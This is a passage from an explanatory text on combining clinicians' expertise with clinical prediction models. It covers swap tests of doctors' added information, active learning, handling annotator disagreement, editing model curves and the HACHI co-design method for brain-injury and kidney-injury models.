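| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 99% | 24% |

The doctors' results lie almost exactly on the score's ROC curve, between the points for thresholds 0 and 1. Judging by these averages, a hospital could replace the doctors' decisions with a low threshold and lose nothing.

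The researchers then checked for patterns that the averages did not show. They matched pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. Suppose a doctor hospitalised one patient, who later needed urgent treatment, and sent home the other, who stayed well. Swapping these two correct decisions would produce two errors. If doctors had used only the nine facts and guesswork, swaps would remove errors as often as they added them.

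Among 500 pairs, 21 swaps added errors and two removed them. The other 477 left the number of errors unchanged, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If each of the other 23 swaps had been equally likely to add or remove errors, a result at least this favourable to the doctors would occur about once in 30,000 tries.

The doctors must have used information outside the nine facts. The test cannot identify it, but blood thinners are a plausible example. They make severe bleeding more likely, the score doesn't include them, and a patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have no record of taking them. A doctor can ask the patient, but no algorithm trained only on the nine facts can recover the answer. In the example with 1,000 patients, the family history of the woman who scores 0.07 is the same kind of information.

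Doctors can be less accurate than an algorithm overall, because they weigh the evidence inconsistently, and still know facts that would improve its predictions. This is the main reply to the argument that a hospital should automate a decision once an algorithm makes it more accurately than doctors do.

The swap test shows that doctors add information but not for which patients. When the team grouped 2,893 of the patients by the nine facts, they got 669 groups, most of them far too small to analyse. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore merged patients who were different on paper but whom an algorithm could not usefully tell apart. A group qualifies if, within it,

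|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f under consideration

Here X is the patient's data, f(X) is the model's prediction, and Y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the prediction and the outcome rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. In such a group, none of the models is much use for predicting which patients will have a bad outcome. If the doctors' decisions still vary with the outcomes, the doctors are adding something that those models cannot.

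The researchers also proved a minimum for the improvement. Write Ŷ for the doctor's decision, and measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. Within a group, a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision alone satisfies

error with the doctor ≤ error of any of the models − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 50 are diseased, and the models cannot separate them from the others at all, so α is 0. The best model prediction is 0.5 for everyone, with an error of 0.25. A doctor says yes to 40 of the diseased patients and 20 of the healthy ones. Two-thirds of the patients who get a yes are diseased, compared with a quarter of those who get a no. Using those two rates as predictions lowers the error to 0.208. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, so the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.04, and the actual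 gain is 0.042.

For the emergency patients, the researchers considered all decision trees with up to three levels of questions, and the method produced seven groups. Among 724 patients whom the researchers had set aside, doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that the doctors hospitalised 86% of patients, so a decision to hospitalise carried little information.

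Doctors' opinions might be more useful for some groups of patients than for others. The researchers tried a rule that used doctors' opinions for only one of the seven groups and treated all patients within each of the other six the same way. It hospitalised 97.4% of the patients who needed it and 53.6% of those who did not. Doctors deciding alone hospitalised 77.0% of the patients who did not need it. But guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, so a hospital could not safely adopt this rule.

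Experts can also find information that algorithms miss in the same data. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average. All eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung in 148 of the images. In that group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients who didn't have one, but missed between 7% and 27% of those who did.

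These radiologists had only the X-rays, so they could not have used outside facts. The images contained information that the algorithms' answers did not reflect, and better training might capture it. Since the comparison used yes-or-no answers, a higher threshold might also have cleared some of the same patients. Neither better training nor a higher threshold would correct a bleeding score that has no record of blood thinners.

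Shah and colleagues object that tests of this kind measure what doctors know, not whether it changes a decision. In their X-ray study, the cases in which a radiologist most improved the prediction tended to be those in which the decision also improved when the threshold was 1/2, but not when it was 5/6. When radiologists could review only a tenth of the cases at a threshold of 1/2, choosing those in which their opinion was most likely to improve the decision added 8.8 correct decisions per 100 patients. Choosing the cases in which they were likely to add the most information added 4.6, and choosing at random added 3.9.

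### The correctable set

In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, Zhu (2026) proposes that segmentation software should estimate whether an expert can repair an error before asking for help. This software outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, and a clinician can correct the outline with a few clicks.

The first step is to set limits on which questions the program may ask, how much of the clinician's time it may take, and how far an answer may alter the model. The second is to identify every outline the program could produce within those limits, given any plausible answers. Zhu calls these outlines the reachable set. The correctable set contains only the reachable outlines that a clinician would accept for the purpose at hand. If the correctable set is empty, no permitted question can lead to an acceptable outline.

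The same reasoning applies to a classifier. Suppose a clinic wants to find at least 90 of the 100 diseased patients in the example with no more than 200 false alarms, and can only choose a threshold of 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 or 0.55. Only 0.05 finds enough patients, but it gives 308 false alarms, so the correctable set is empty. If the clinic could cope with 310 false alarms, 0.05 would qualify and the error would be repairable, even with the same patients.

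Clicks are a weak tool because they carry little information. A click on a scan of 512 by 512 pixels carries at most 19 bits, equivalent to the answers to 19 yes-or-no questions. Eighteen of those bits give its position, and one gives whether that spot belongs inside the outline. Most clicks carry far less because their rough position is predictable. A new type of scanner can change thousands of the numbers that a network computes from an image. A few clicks cannot specify all those changes, but they can help the program choose between outlines it has already identified as possible.

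Labels have a similar limit. Twenty yes-or-no labels can pick out one of about a million possible boundaries, but this helps only if at least one of those boundaries is good. The slider for fused glands in the SMILY search program needed only 20 labelled images, presumably because the network had already learned to represent that kind of tissue difference.

Zhu then gives a rule for each case. The program accepts its own outline if the estimated risk is below a limit that researchers have checked at other hospitals. Otherwise, it may ask the clinician a question if an acceptable outline is probably within reach and the question is worth its cost:

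value of asking = expected cost of stopping now − expected cost of stopping after the answer − cost of asking

Stopping means accepting the outline or handing the case to a person, whichever has the lower expected loss. If asking has no positive value, or an acceptable outline is probably unachievable, the program defers the whole case to a clinician for review. The size of an error doesn't determine whether an expert can repair it. One click may fix a badly wrong outline, while a nearly correct one may be impossible to repair because experts disagree about the last few millimetres.

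The method's weak point is its estimate of which errors a clinician can repair. Nobody knows the correct outline in advance, so the program would have to learn to make this estimate from recorded and simulated sessions, and simulated clinicians may be easier to satisfy than real ones. Zhu also lists new scanners among the problems that a limited intervention can generally repair. This fits poorly with the argument about clicks unless the model already performs fairly well on the new images. The paper contains no new data, and nobody has tested the method with clinicians. Zhu suggests trying it first on existing scans with simulated users, and accepts that the approach fails if the estimate does no better than chance on images from new hospitals.

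## Getting labels that move the boundary

When the checks point to wrong or missing labels, experts can label more patients or correct old labels, as doctors do with cell types in Rhino-Cyt. Experts usually have time to label far fewer patients than are available, so the team has to choose which ones to label. It also needs a rule for patients whom two experts label differently.

### What one label does to the model

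Training changes the model's weights in small steps. In logistic regression, each labelled patient changes the weight of feature j by

change in wⱼ = η(y − p)xⱼ

Here y is the label (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy), p is the patient's current score, xⱼ is the value of the feature, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The size of the difference y − p determines how strongly the label shifts the boundary. For a patient who scores 0.5, it is 0.5 whichever label the expert gives. For a patient who scores 0.02, it is 0.02 if the expert's label is healthy and 0.98 if it is diseased.

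In a calibrated model, only 2% of the patients who score 0.02 turn out to be diseased. The average strength at a score of p is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

which is 0.5 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.04 at 0.02. Labels for uncertain patients usually change the model more for this reason. But the strongest pull of all comes from a patient about whom the model was confident and wrong. The formula also includes xⱼ, so a patient with an extreme value pulls harder than others, even if the value is a typing error.

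Most software treats a score near 0.5 as uncertain. In the example with 1,000 patients, where the threshold is 0.10, a team checking the boundary should look for scores near 0.10 instead.

### Finding a cut-off with ten labels

In another invented group of 1,000 patients, a single blood value perfectly separates the healthy from the sick. Nobody knows the cut-off, but an expert can find out whether any one patient is sick. The program sorts the patients from lowest value to highest and selects number 500 for the expert to check. If that patient is healthy, the cut-off must be higher, so the program selects number 750 next. If the patient is sick, it selects number 250. Each answer halves the range. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 positions, which is enough to locate the cut-off among its 1,001 possible positions, counting both ends.

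Ten labels for randomly chosen patients would do much worse, leaving an average of about 180 patients between the highest value labeled healthy and the lowest labeled sick.

The search depends on every answer being right. If the expert is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all ten answers are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An early mistake does the most damage. Suppose the true cut-off lies just above patient 700, and the expert wrongly calls patient 500 sick. The program then searches only among the first 499, finds them all healthy, and places the cut-off just below patient 500. The nine later answers are correct but don't reveal the mistake, which leaves about 200 healthy patients on the wrong side. Labelling a few extra patients on both sides of the final cut-off would expose the mistake.

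Several experts can also label each patient, with the majority deciding.

| Labels per patient | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that all ten answers are right | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |

With three labels, the team can ask for the third only when the first two differ. This gives the same majority and needs about 22 labels on average instead of 30.

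These figures assume that experts err independently and equally often for every patient. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases, where three doctors may all be wrong for the same reason. The program also selects those cases. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* that when software selects uncertain images, it is in practice selecting those on which expert graders disagree.

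### Random, uncertain and varied choices

Active learning extends the idea of the search to models with many features. The software scores the unlabelled patients, selects a batch for the expert to label, retrains the model on those labels and repeats. Uncertainty sampling selects the patients for whom the current model's predictions are least certain. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, also describes methods that train several models and select the patients for whom their predictions differ most, and methods that select the patients whose labels are expected to change the model most. Selecting for variety means choosing patients who differ from one another and from those already labelled. Random selection is the baseline against which these methods are compared.

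Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, estimated how many labels nine methods would need to reach a target accuracy. They used image collections that already had labels. For four of the methods and three of the collections, the estimates were:

| Method | Fetal ultrasound, 85% accuracy | Brain tumour MRI, 95% accuracy | Breast ultrasound, 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
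| Uncertainty (margin) | 435 | 947 | 208 |
| Random | 684 | 1,800 | 265 |
| Variety (CoreSet) | 1,456 | 1,351 | 316 |
| Coverage of the feature space (ProbCover) | 2,418 | 3,099 | 225 |

Uncertainty sampling needed fewer labels than random choice in all three collections. Choosing images for variety sometimes needed more than twice as many labels as random choice, perhaps because a varied set includes many images far from any boundary.

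The best method also depends on the model. Parise and Mac Namee (2024), in *Explainable Interactive Machine Learning Medical Image Analysis*, used simulated labels to compare random choice with two versions of uncertainty sampling, margin and least confidence. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, a large neural network reached 87.8% accuracy with margin sampling and 79.8% with random choice. A smaller network reached 80.8% with margin sampling, 83.8% with random choice, and 86.9% with least confidence. The two versions of uncertainty sampling rank cases identically when there are only two possible answers, as here, so the six-point gap between them must come from chance or from details of the software. Many published differences between methods are no larger than this gap.

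Tests with stored or simulated labels also leave out the human labeller. Zhu points out that simulated users don't spend time searching an image, don't get tired and aren't influenced by misleading outputs.

Kim and colleagues trained a model to detect signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, using labels from two ophthalmologists at a hospital in Seoul. They started with 81 labelled images and added 50 more in each of eight rounds, a pace that matched the time the doctors could spare. They scored the model from 0 to 1 on how well it found and located lesions, and averaged the scores over three runs.

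After one round, choosing images at random had raised the score from 0.14 to 0.25, while uncertainty sampling had lowered it to 0.12. The early model was too poor for its uncertainty to identify useful images. After seven rounds, the highest score was 0.40, from a mixture in which each batch contained the 35 images with the lowest confidence and 15 random ones. Uncertainty sampling alone reached 0.37 and random choice 0.36. The mixture's advantage over random choice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The mixture also saved little work compared with labelling all 481 images, which gave the same score.

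When the early model can't guide the choice, a varied first batch is not always better than a random one. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) compared five ways of choosing a first batch for software that outlines organs and lesions. With one set of image features, CoreSet averaged 68.3 on spleen scans, random choice 61.6, and ProbCover 53.9. On images of the bowel, random choice beat all five methods.

Even with a good model, uncertainty sampling can miss some sick patients entirely. Suppose the 30 patients with the lowest values in the sorted line are also sick, because the blood value is dangerous at both extremes. The search starts in the middle and narrows toward the upper cut-off, so it never selects them for labeling. A random sample of 100 patients would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Uncertainty sampling would also miss the eight diseased patients who score under 0.05 in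 the main example. Random sampling would find them slowly, because 100 labels in their score band would turn up only one or two.

Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on outliers. A blurred scan or a record with a mistyped value may stay uncertain however many similar cases the expert labels. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* that methods that choose for variety tend to pick too many similar, typical images and miss medically important exceptions.

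Their own method generates artificial ultrasound images that the model would be uncertain about, finds the real images most like them, and sends only the real ones for labelling. They estimate that it would reduce labelling work by 24% to 84% compared with choosing images at random. The estimate comes from a study with six radiologists and a model of labelling effort, not from measurements in a working hospital.

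A short trial could help a team choose a method. Machnio and colleagues fit a learning curve to each method's early results and discard any method whose curve levels off below the target accuracy. Among methods within 5% of the lowest predicted labelling cost, they prefer the one whose cost changes least if the target moves. However, their trials labelled up to 30% of the training images. For the fetal scans, 30% is more than 2,100 images, about five times as many as the best method needed. A team with a small budget would do better to start with random patients, then select uncertain patients along with a fixed share of random ones.

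The learning curve can flatten early. In *SpatialFinder*, a pathologist's labels helped a program rank regions of tissue, and most of the improvement came in the first 5 to 20 minutes of labelling.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

All these methods treat the expert's answer as correct. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when experts disagree. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 patient records from A (fairly stable) to E (severely unstable), using six values that included heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on 2,600 records from another intensive-care unit.

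They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between pairs of models, measured by κ, averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. A patient's grade therefore depended heavily on whose labels had trained the model.

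Some of the disagreement seems to have come from consultants consistently applying different rules, rather than from carelessness. The researchers tested how well each model could reproduce the labels it had learned from, and took this as a sign of how consistently the consultant had applied a rule. The models for consultants 2 and 8 both did well. But consultant 2 gave 10% of the patients an E and 3.3% a C, while consultant 8 gave 1.7% an E and 36.7% a C, which suggests that their rules put the boundaries in different places.

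The usual solution is a majority vote. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.254 on the outside records. Using only the consultants whose labels were easiest to reproduce raised the score to 0.438. The researchers recommend checking each labeller's consistency before combining votes.

The evidence for that advice is weak. An expert who always applies the same wrong rule would pass the consistency check. In one version of the test that used several hours of data per patient, the models of more consistent consultants tended to do worse, and removing the inconsistent ones improved the vote only slightly. The outside records were also an odd test of the labels, because the consultants had been grading severity, not predicting discharge. All the patients either left intensive care alive or died within the hour, and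 the researchers counted only A as correct for survivors and only E for deaths, so a model that gave a middle grade was always marked wrong.

### Adjudication and models of labeller error

Adjudication gives disputed cases to another expert. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, pairs of experts answered 500 questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed on 65.2% of the answers. A senior blood specialist settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2% because too many experts had abstained. Only 12 of the 143 settled cases (8.4%) involved a disagreement that mattered clinically. In most of the others, the answers were equivalent or the difference would not have changed a decision. Clearer instructions might have spared the specialist much of this work.

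Adjudicating only disputed cases misses mistakes that the first labellers share. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) studied people who checked medical text for errors. The first labellers mostly agreed that passages had no error, while the medical experts who reviewed passages afterwards more often agreed that there was one. The groups saw different subsets of the text, which may explain part of the contrast. Even so, an adjudicator should also see a random sample of the cases the first labellers agreed on.

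Some teams give senior experts' votes more weight. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), two senior stroke physicians had a weight of 0.7 each, and four medical students had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The physicians' combined weight of 1.4 exceeds the students' 0.8, so the students can affect the result only when the physicians disagree.

Instead of assuming who is reliable, a team can estimate it from the labels. The Dawid-Skene method, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, gives each labeller a table of error rates. With two possible labels, the probability that a patient is diseased is proportional to

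prevalence × the probability of each labeller's answer if the patient is diseased

and the probability that the patient is healthy has the same form. For example, suppose that prevalence is 10%. Dr A recognises 95% of diseased patients and wrongly labels 2% of healthy ones as diseased. Drs B and C each recognise 60% and wrongly label 20%. Dr A says yes, and the others say no:

diseased: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0152

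healthy: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0115

The probability of disease is 0.0152 / (0.0152 + 0.0115), or 57%, although a majority vote would say no.

The experts' error rates are unknown at the start, so the software can begin with majority labels, use them to estimate each expert's error rates, recalculate the labels from those rates, and repeat until both stop changing. If most of the experts share a bias, the method will treat their biased labels as correct. It also assumes that an expert is equally likely to misjudge every patient with the same diagnosis, so it treats an obvious melanoma as no easier to diagnose than a doubtful one.

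A related method, GLAD, adds the difficulty of the case. If α is the labeller's ability and β is higher for easier cases, then

probability of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A labeller with an ability of 2 would be right 95% of the time on a case with β = 1.5, but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a collection of skin images for testing data-cleaning methods, used this approach to combine 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers. The workers it had to allow for included novices and people who deliberately answered badly.

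Allowing for labelling errors also seems to help in active learning. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) tested methods for choosing which examples to label, using labels from real people. One test used 1,000 scientific sentences with five labels each. Methods designed for imperfect labellers generally did better than methods that assume every label is correct.

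### Training the labellers

Teaching the labellers first is another way to reduce errors. Cha (2025), in *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, tested this with 127 doctors, none of them radiologists. Sixty-two sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, and 65 distinguished oedema (fluid in the lungs) from pneumonia.

Each doctor worked with a small neural network already trained on 90 labelled images. In each of four rounds, the doctor took a test of 20 images and then looked at seven training images for 12 seconds each. About half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw the correct labels with these seven images, and the others saw only the images. The doctor then labelled 30 new images by moving a slider to show how likely each diagnosis was, and the network retrained from scratch with the added labels.

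The trained and untrained groups were about equally accurate at the start. By the last round, the trained doctors were ahead by 0.77 standard deviations at telling normal from abnormal and by 1.01 at telling oedema from pneumonia. The networks that had learned from them were ahead by 0.55 and 1.02. When Cha replaced the doctors with neural networks, these also learned from the labelled images, but their learning did not meaningfully improve the models they taught.

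This is good evidence that a few minutes with labelled examples can improve both the labels and the model. The program selected the 30 images at random, so the result isn't evidence about which patients to choose. The final test had only 20 images, so each was worth five percentage points. The examples and test images came from the same collections. If those collections contain systematic labelling errors, the doctors may have learned to repeat them, and this would have counted as progress on the test.

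A program can also help labellers by marking likely lesions in advance. In Kim and colleagues' study, the two ophthalmologists labelled 36 images, one with the model's suggestions and the other without, and swapped roles for half of the images. The suggestions saved no significant time, but the doctors marked more lesions with them, mainly microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss. Some of the extra marks could be false, since a doctor may accept a confident suggestion too readily. The researchers have not yet measured how often this happens.

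### Showing the model where to look

An ordinary label records the diagnosis but not where the condition appears in the image. *MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets physicians supply both for images that can show several conditions at once. Models that classify these images often do badly on rare conditions and confuse those that tend to occur together.

The program displays a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answer. If the model has looked in the wrong place, the physician draws an outline around the right one. Retraining then reduces

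prediction error + λ × (average squared difference between heatmap and outline)

where λ depends on how common the condition is in the data. To save time, the program can put first the images with the least confident predictions, the most scattered heatmaps, or conditions that often appear together.

In a test on chest X-rays, physicians outlined 100 images, chosen mainly for pleural thickening, a rare finding in the data. Retraining on these images without the outlines left the AUC at 0.613, while including the outlines raised it to 0.675. Sensitivity rose from 31% to 38%, and positive predictive value from 13% to 16%, so about five in six flags were still false alarms. Choosing images for the rare finding worked better than choosing 100 at random, which gave an AUC of 0.631. With 50 images, the AUCs were 0.620 and 0.610, respectively. Shi and colleagues give a single figure for each strategy,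 so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

They then gave the program to six ear, nose and throat doctors, each paired with an engineer, to improve a model for ear images. The doctors corrected between 18 and 49 labels in about 6 to 19 minutes. They found the program easy to use and rated its effect on rare conditions at 5.7 out of 7. The engineers gave it 4.8, and two of them noted that the measured performance had barely changed. The heatmaps had moved towards the right places, which may have impressed the doctors even if the diagnoses improved little.

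### Decisions to make before labelling starts

The team should decide who will label and what information they will see. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum specialists worked from full charts and X-rays. A third settled seven disputed cases, but privacy rules limited this specialist to written summaries, so the person with the final say had the least information. The study did set a useful rule in advance that the first two specialists would have to go back and align their standards if their agreement fell below a κ of 0.60.

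For a fixed number of labels, collecting more per patient means labelling fewer patients. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined this trade-off using speech and dialogue that several people had labelled for emotion. The second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the same number of labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. Medical labels may behave differently, but a sensible compromise is to give most patients one label and reserve second opinions for patients near the boundary and for a random sample, which is used to measure agreement.

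"Unsure" needs a definition, because it could mean that the image is poor, that the record lacks a fact, or that the case is borderline. In the preprint *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a case went to the senior specialist if one expert abstained, and the researchers dropped it if both did. Dropping cases makes the data cleaner but removes some of the patients who are hardest to classify.

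*Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision*, a 2026 proposal, would keep raters' disagreement in the labels for borderline cases. If two of three raters say yes, the label (y in the training formula) is about 0.67 instead of 1. Training then raises a score of 0.5 but lowers a score of 0.9, so the model learns to score the case as uncertain rather than as a definite yes.

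Finally, the team must decide how much weight to give new labels. Fifty new labels added to 10,000 old records make up only 0.5% of the training data and may hardly move the boundary. Counting each new label 20 times raises their share to 9%, but a single wrong label then does as much damage as 20. The extra weight is easiest to justify for labels that two experts have confirmed. Patients chosen because the classifier was uncertain about them also don't represent the whole group. In the main example, 42% of patients who score between 0.30 and 0.55 have the disease, compared with 10% of the whole group, so the team should estimate prevalence and accuracy only from patients it chose at random.

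## Correcting the data, the features and the shape of the model

Relabelling patients doesn't help when every label is correct but the model still learns a misleading pattern from them. In the best-known case, from the 1990s, US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

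The model was still dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but only 5% die with intensive care. Among other patients, 10% die with ordinary care. The records then show a death rate of 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. A prediction of 5% is correct for a patient with asthma who will go to intensive care, but if the hospital sends that patient home because of the model, the real risk is at least four times as high.

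The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma pattern only because another model consisted of readable rules, and they couldn't tell what else the network had learned.

### Editing a risk curve by hand

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

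z = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The total z becomes a score as it does in logistic regression, which is the special case where every curve is a straight line. The new model also allowed some pairs of features to act together. Apart from those pairs, each curve shows the feature's whole effect, whereas an average curve from another kind of model can hide interactions. The new model also rated asthma as protective, but this time a doctor could see the error and change that one term.

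GAM Changer, a program that researchers at Georgia Tech, Microsoft and elsewhere introduced in 2021, lets people make such changes on screen. A doctor can drag part of a curve up or down, flatten it, smooth it, or make it rise throughout, and the program shows how the edit affects accuracy.

An edit moves the decision boundary only for the patients it covers. Suppose a doctor raises the age curve by 0.4 between 80 and 90. This multiplies the predicted odds of disease by e^0.4, or about 1.5, for everyone in that age range. A patient of 84 who scored 0.07 now scores 0.101 and crosses a threshold of 0.10, while a patient of 60 keeps the same score. For patients in their eighties, the edit has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.07. It also changes how patients of different ages rank against each other, so it can raise or lower the AUC, which changing the threshold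 for everyone cannot do.

Deleting a feature is a cruder correction. If the team removes asthma from the pneumonia data and retrains, the model may learn the same pattern from a related feature, such as an inhaler on the medication list. Training with asthma included and then editing its term partly avoids this problem, because the asthma term has already absorbed much of the effect.

Adding a feature can be more precise than moving the threshold. The woman who scores 0.07 in the main example has a family history that isn't among the classifier's inputs. Her odds would have to rise by a factor of 1.48 to bring her score to 0.10. If the team records family history and retraining gives it a weight of at least 0.39, she crosses the boundary, provided that the rest of her score stays the same. Most of the other 149 patients in her score band stay below it unless they also have a family history.

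### A brain-injury model in four rounds

Curve editing starts from a finished model with a fixed list of features. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) present HACHI, a method that involves clinicians earlier, while software is still searching written notes for features.

A language model reads each patient's notes and lists key phrases. A simple statistical model finds the phrases most closely linked to the outcome, and the language model turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The language model then answers the questions for every patient, and a logistic regression uses the answers as features. The program then tries replacement questions, keeping one if it raises the AUC on patients held back from training. After ten attempts, a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the result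 and changes the instructions, the data or the training method for the next round.

The first test concerned children with head injuries. A CT scan can find a brain injury, but its radiation can cause cancer, so doctors want to scan only the children who need it. The team was an emergency paediatrician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. From two campuses of a children's hospital, Oakland and Mission Bay, they took the records of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and asked for a model with five questions.

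The first model's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team, but two of its questions explained the high score. One was whether the notes mentioned a brain bleed, which doctors normally learn from the scan itself. This is leakage, which means the data contain information that won't exist when someone makes the decision. The team had tried to prevent it by excluding notes written after the scan. But half of the children with a recorded bleed had come from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan results, and the notes of others mentioned results despite the time filter.

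The other suspicious question was whether the notes mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. The model was using whether someone had written the score down, whatever the score was. For the second round, the team removed the children whose results had leaked, which left 304 cases, and required every question to be about the patient rather than the notes.

On the cleaned data, the second model reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the first. The second model was therefore better, even though the first had scored 0.92 before the data was cleaned. That earlier score came partly from using a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

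The second model gave a normal coma score in a child aged two or older a weight of +1.50, which multiplies the odds of brain injury by about 4.5, although a normal score should lower them. Because the clinicians objected, the program accepted a question in the third round only if its weight had the expected sign. The language model supplied the expected signs from general medical knowledge. The AUC stayed at 0.90.

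The team then found an AUC of 0.93 at the Oakland campus but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three times as many patients. It is also a trauma centre that receives more serious cases, and loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children much better there. In the fourth round, the team gave the two campuses equal weight in training, so each Mission Bay patient counted about three times as much as one from Oakland. The AUC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay and did not fall at Oakland. In their January preprint, Feng and colleagues had reported the new Mission Bay AUC as 0.80, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

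The fourth model uses loss of consciousness (with a weight of 1.58), altered mental state (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and a normal gait (−0.22). Losing consciousness multiplies the odds of brain injury by about 5 in this model, compared with about 77 in the third, although the other features had changed too.

The preprint also gives each model's specificity when the team set the threshold for a sensitivity of about 91%.

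| Round | Main change | AUC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92, or 0.88 on cleaned data | 48% |
| 2 | Removed leaked results and questions about the notes | 0.90 | 62% |
| 3 | Required weights to have the expected sign | 0.90 | 75% |
| 4 | Gave the two campuses equal weight | 0.91 | 81% |

Specificity improved far more than the AUC, and it matters more for the children because every false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan. But the 95% confidence intervals for specificity are very wide, from 15% to 91% for the first model and from 55% to 88% for the last, so the steady improvement could be partly due to chance.

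### What the feedback added

Feng and colleagues compared HACHI with two alternatives that involved no rounds of feedback. PECARN, the most widely used rule for deciding which children to scan, had an AUC of 0.75. It may have been at a disadvantage because doctors normally apply it while examining a child, whereas here software had to find its criteria in written notes. The other alternative was a model built on a list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, a program that searches the medical literature for doctors. It had an AUC of 0.85.

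HACHI's first model scored 0.88 on the cleaned data, already higher than the OpenEvidence model and PECARN. The automated search therefore accounts for half of the final model's lead over the OpenEvidence model and most of its lead over PECARN, while the clinicians' feedback added 0.03. Without the review, however, the hospital would have believed the figure of 0.92 and might have used a model that relied on scan results to decide who needed a scan.

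Feedback made a bigger difference to the AUC in the second test, which predicted kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. The team, which this time included an anaesthetist, used notes written before the operation for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not. The first model had ten questions and an AUC of 0.60. The language model had been instructed to look for patient characteristics, but the type of surgery often matters more. After the team added surgical factors and some suggestions from the anaesthetist, the AUC rose to 0.70.

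The anaesthetist also worried that two doctors might answer a vague question differently. For the third round, the team required definitions with examples, so "high-risk surgery" came to mean major surgery such as a large abdominal operation, or one with an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. The team also asked the language model to consider medications taken at home, because the anaesthetist suspected they would be useful. None of the final ten questions was mainly about medication, so the search produced little evidence for this idea. The AUC rose again, to 0.73.

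On patients from a later period, the three models had AUCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The improvement from adding surgery persisted in these patients, but the third round didn't improve accuracy further, though its clearer definitions may make the model easier to use consistently. An established kidney-risk score had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66 on the original patients, and a model using 30 factors from OpenEvidence reached 0.70, the same as HACHI's second model. Both comparison methods scored 0.67 on the later patients. Even the final kidney model is a weak basis for reassuring anyone, because at a sensitivity of 92%, its specificity on the original patients was 31%.

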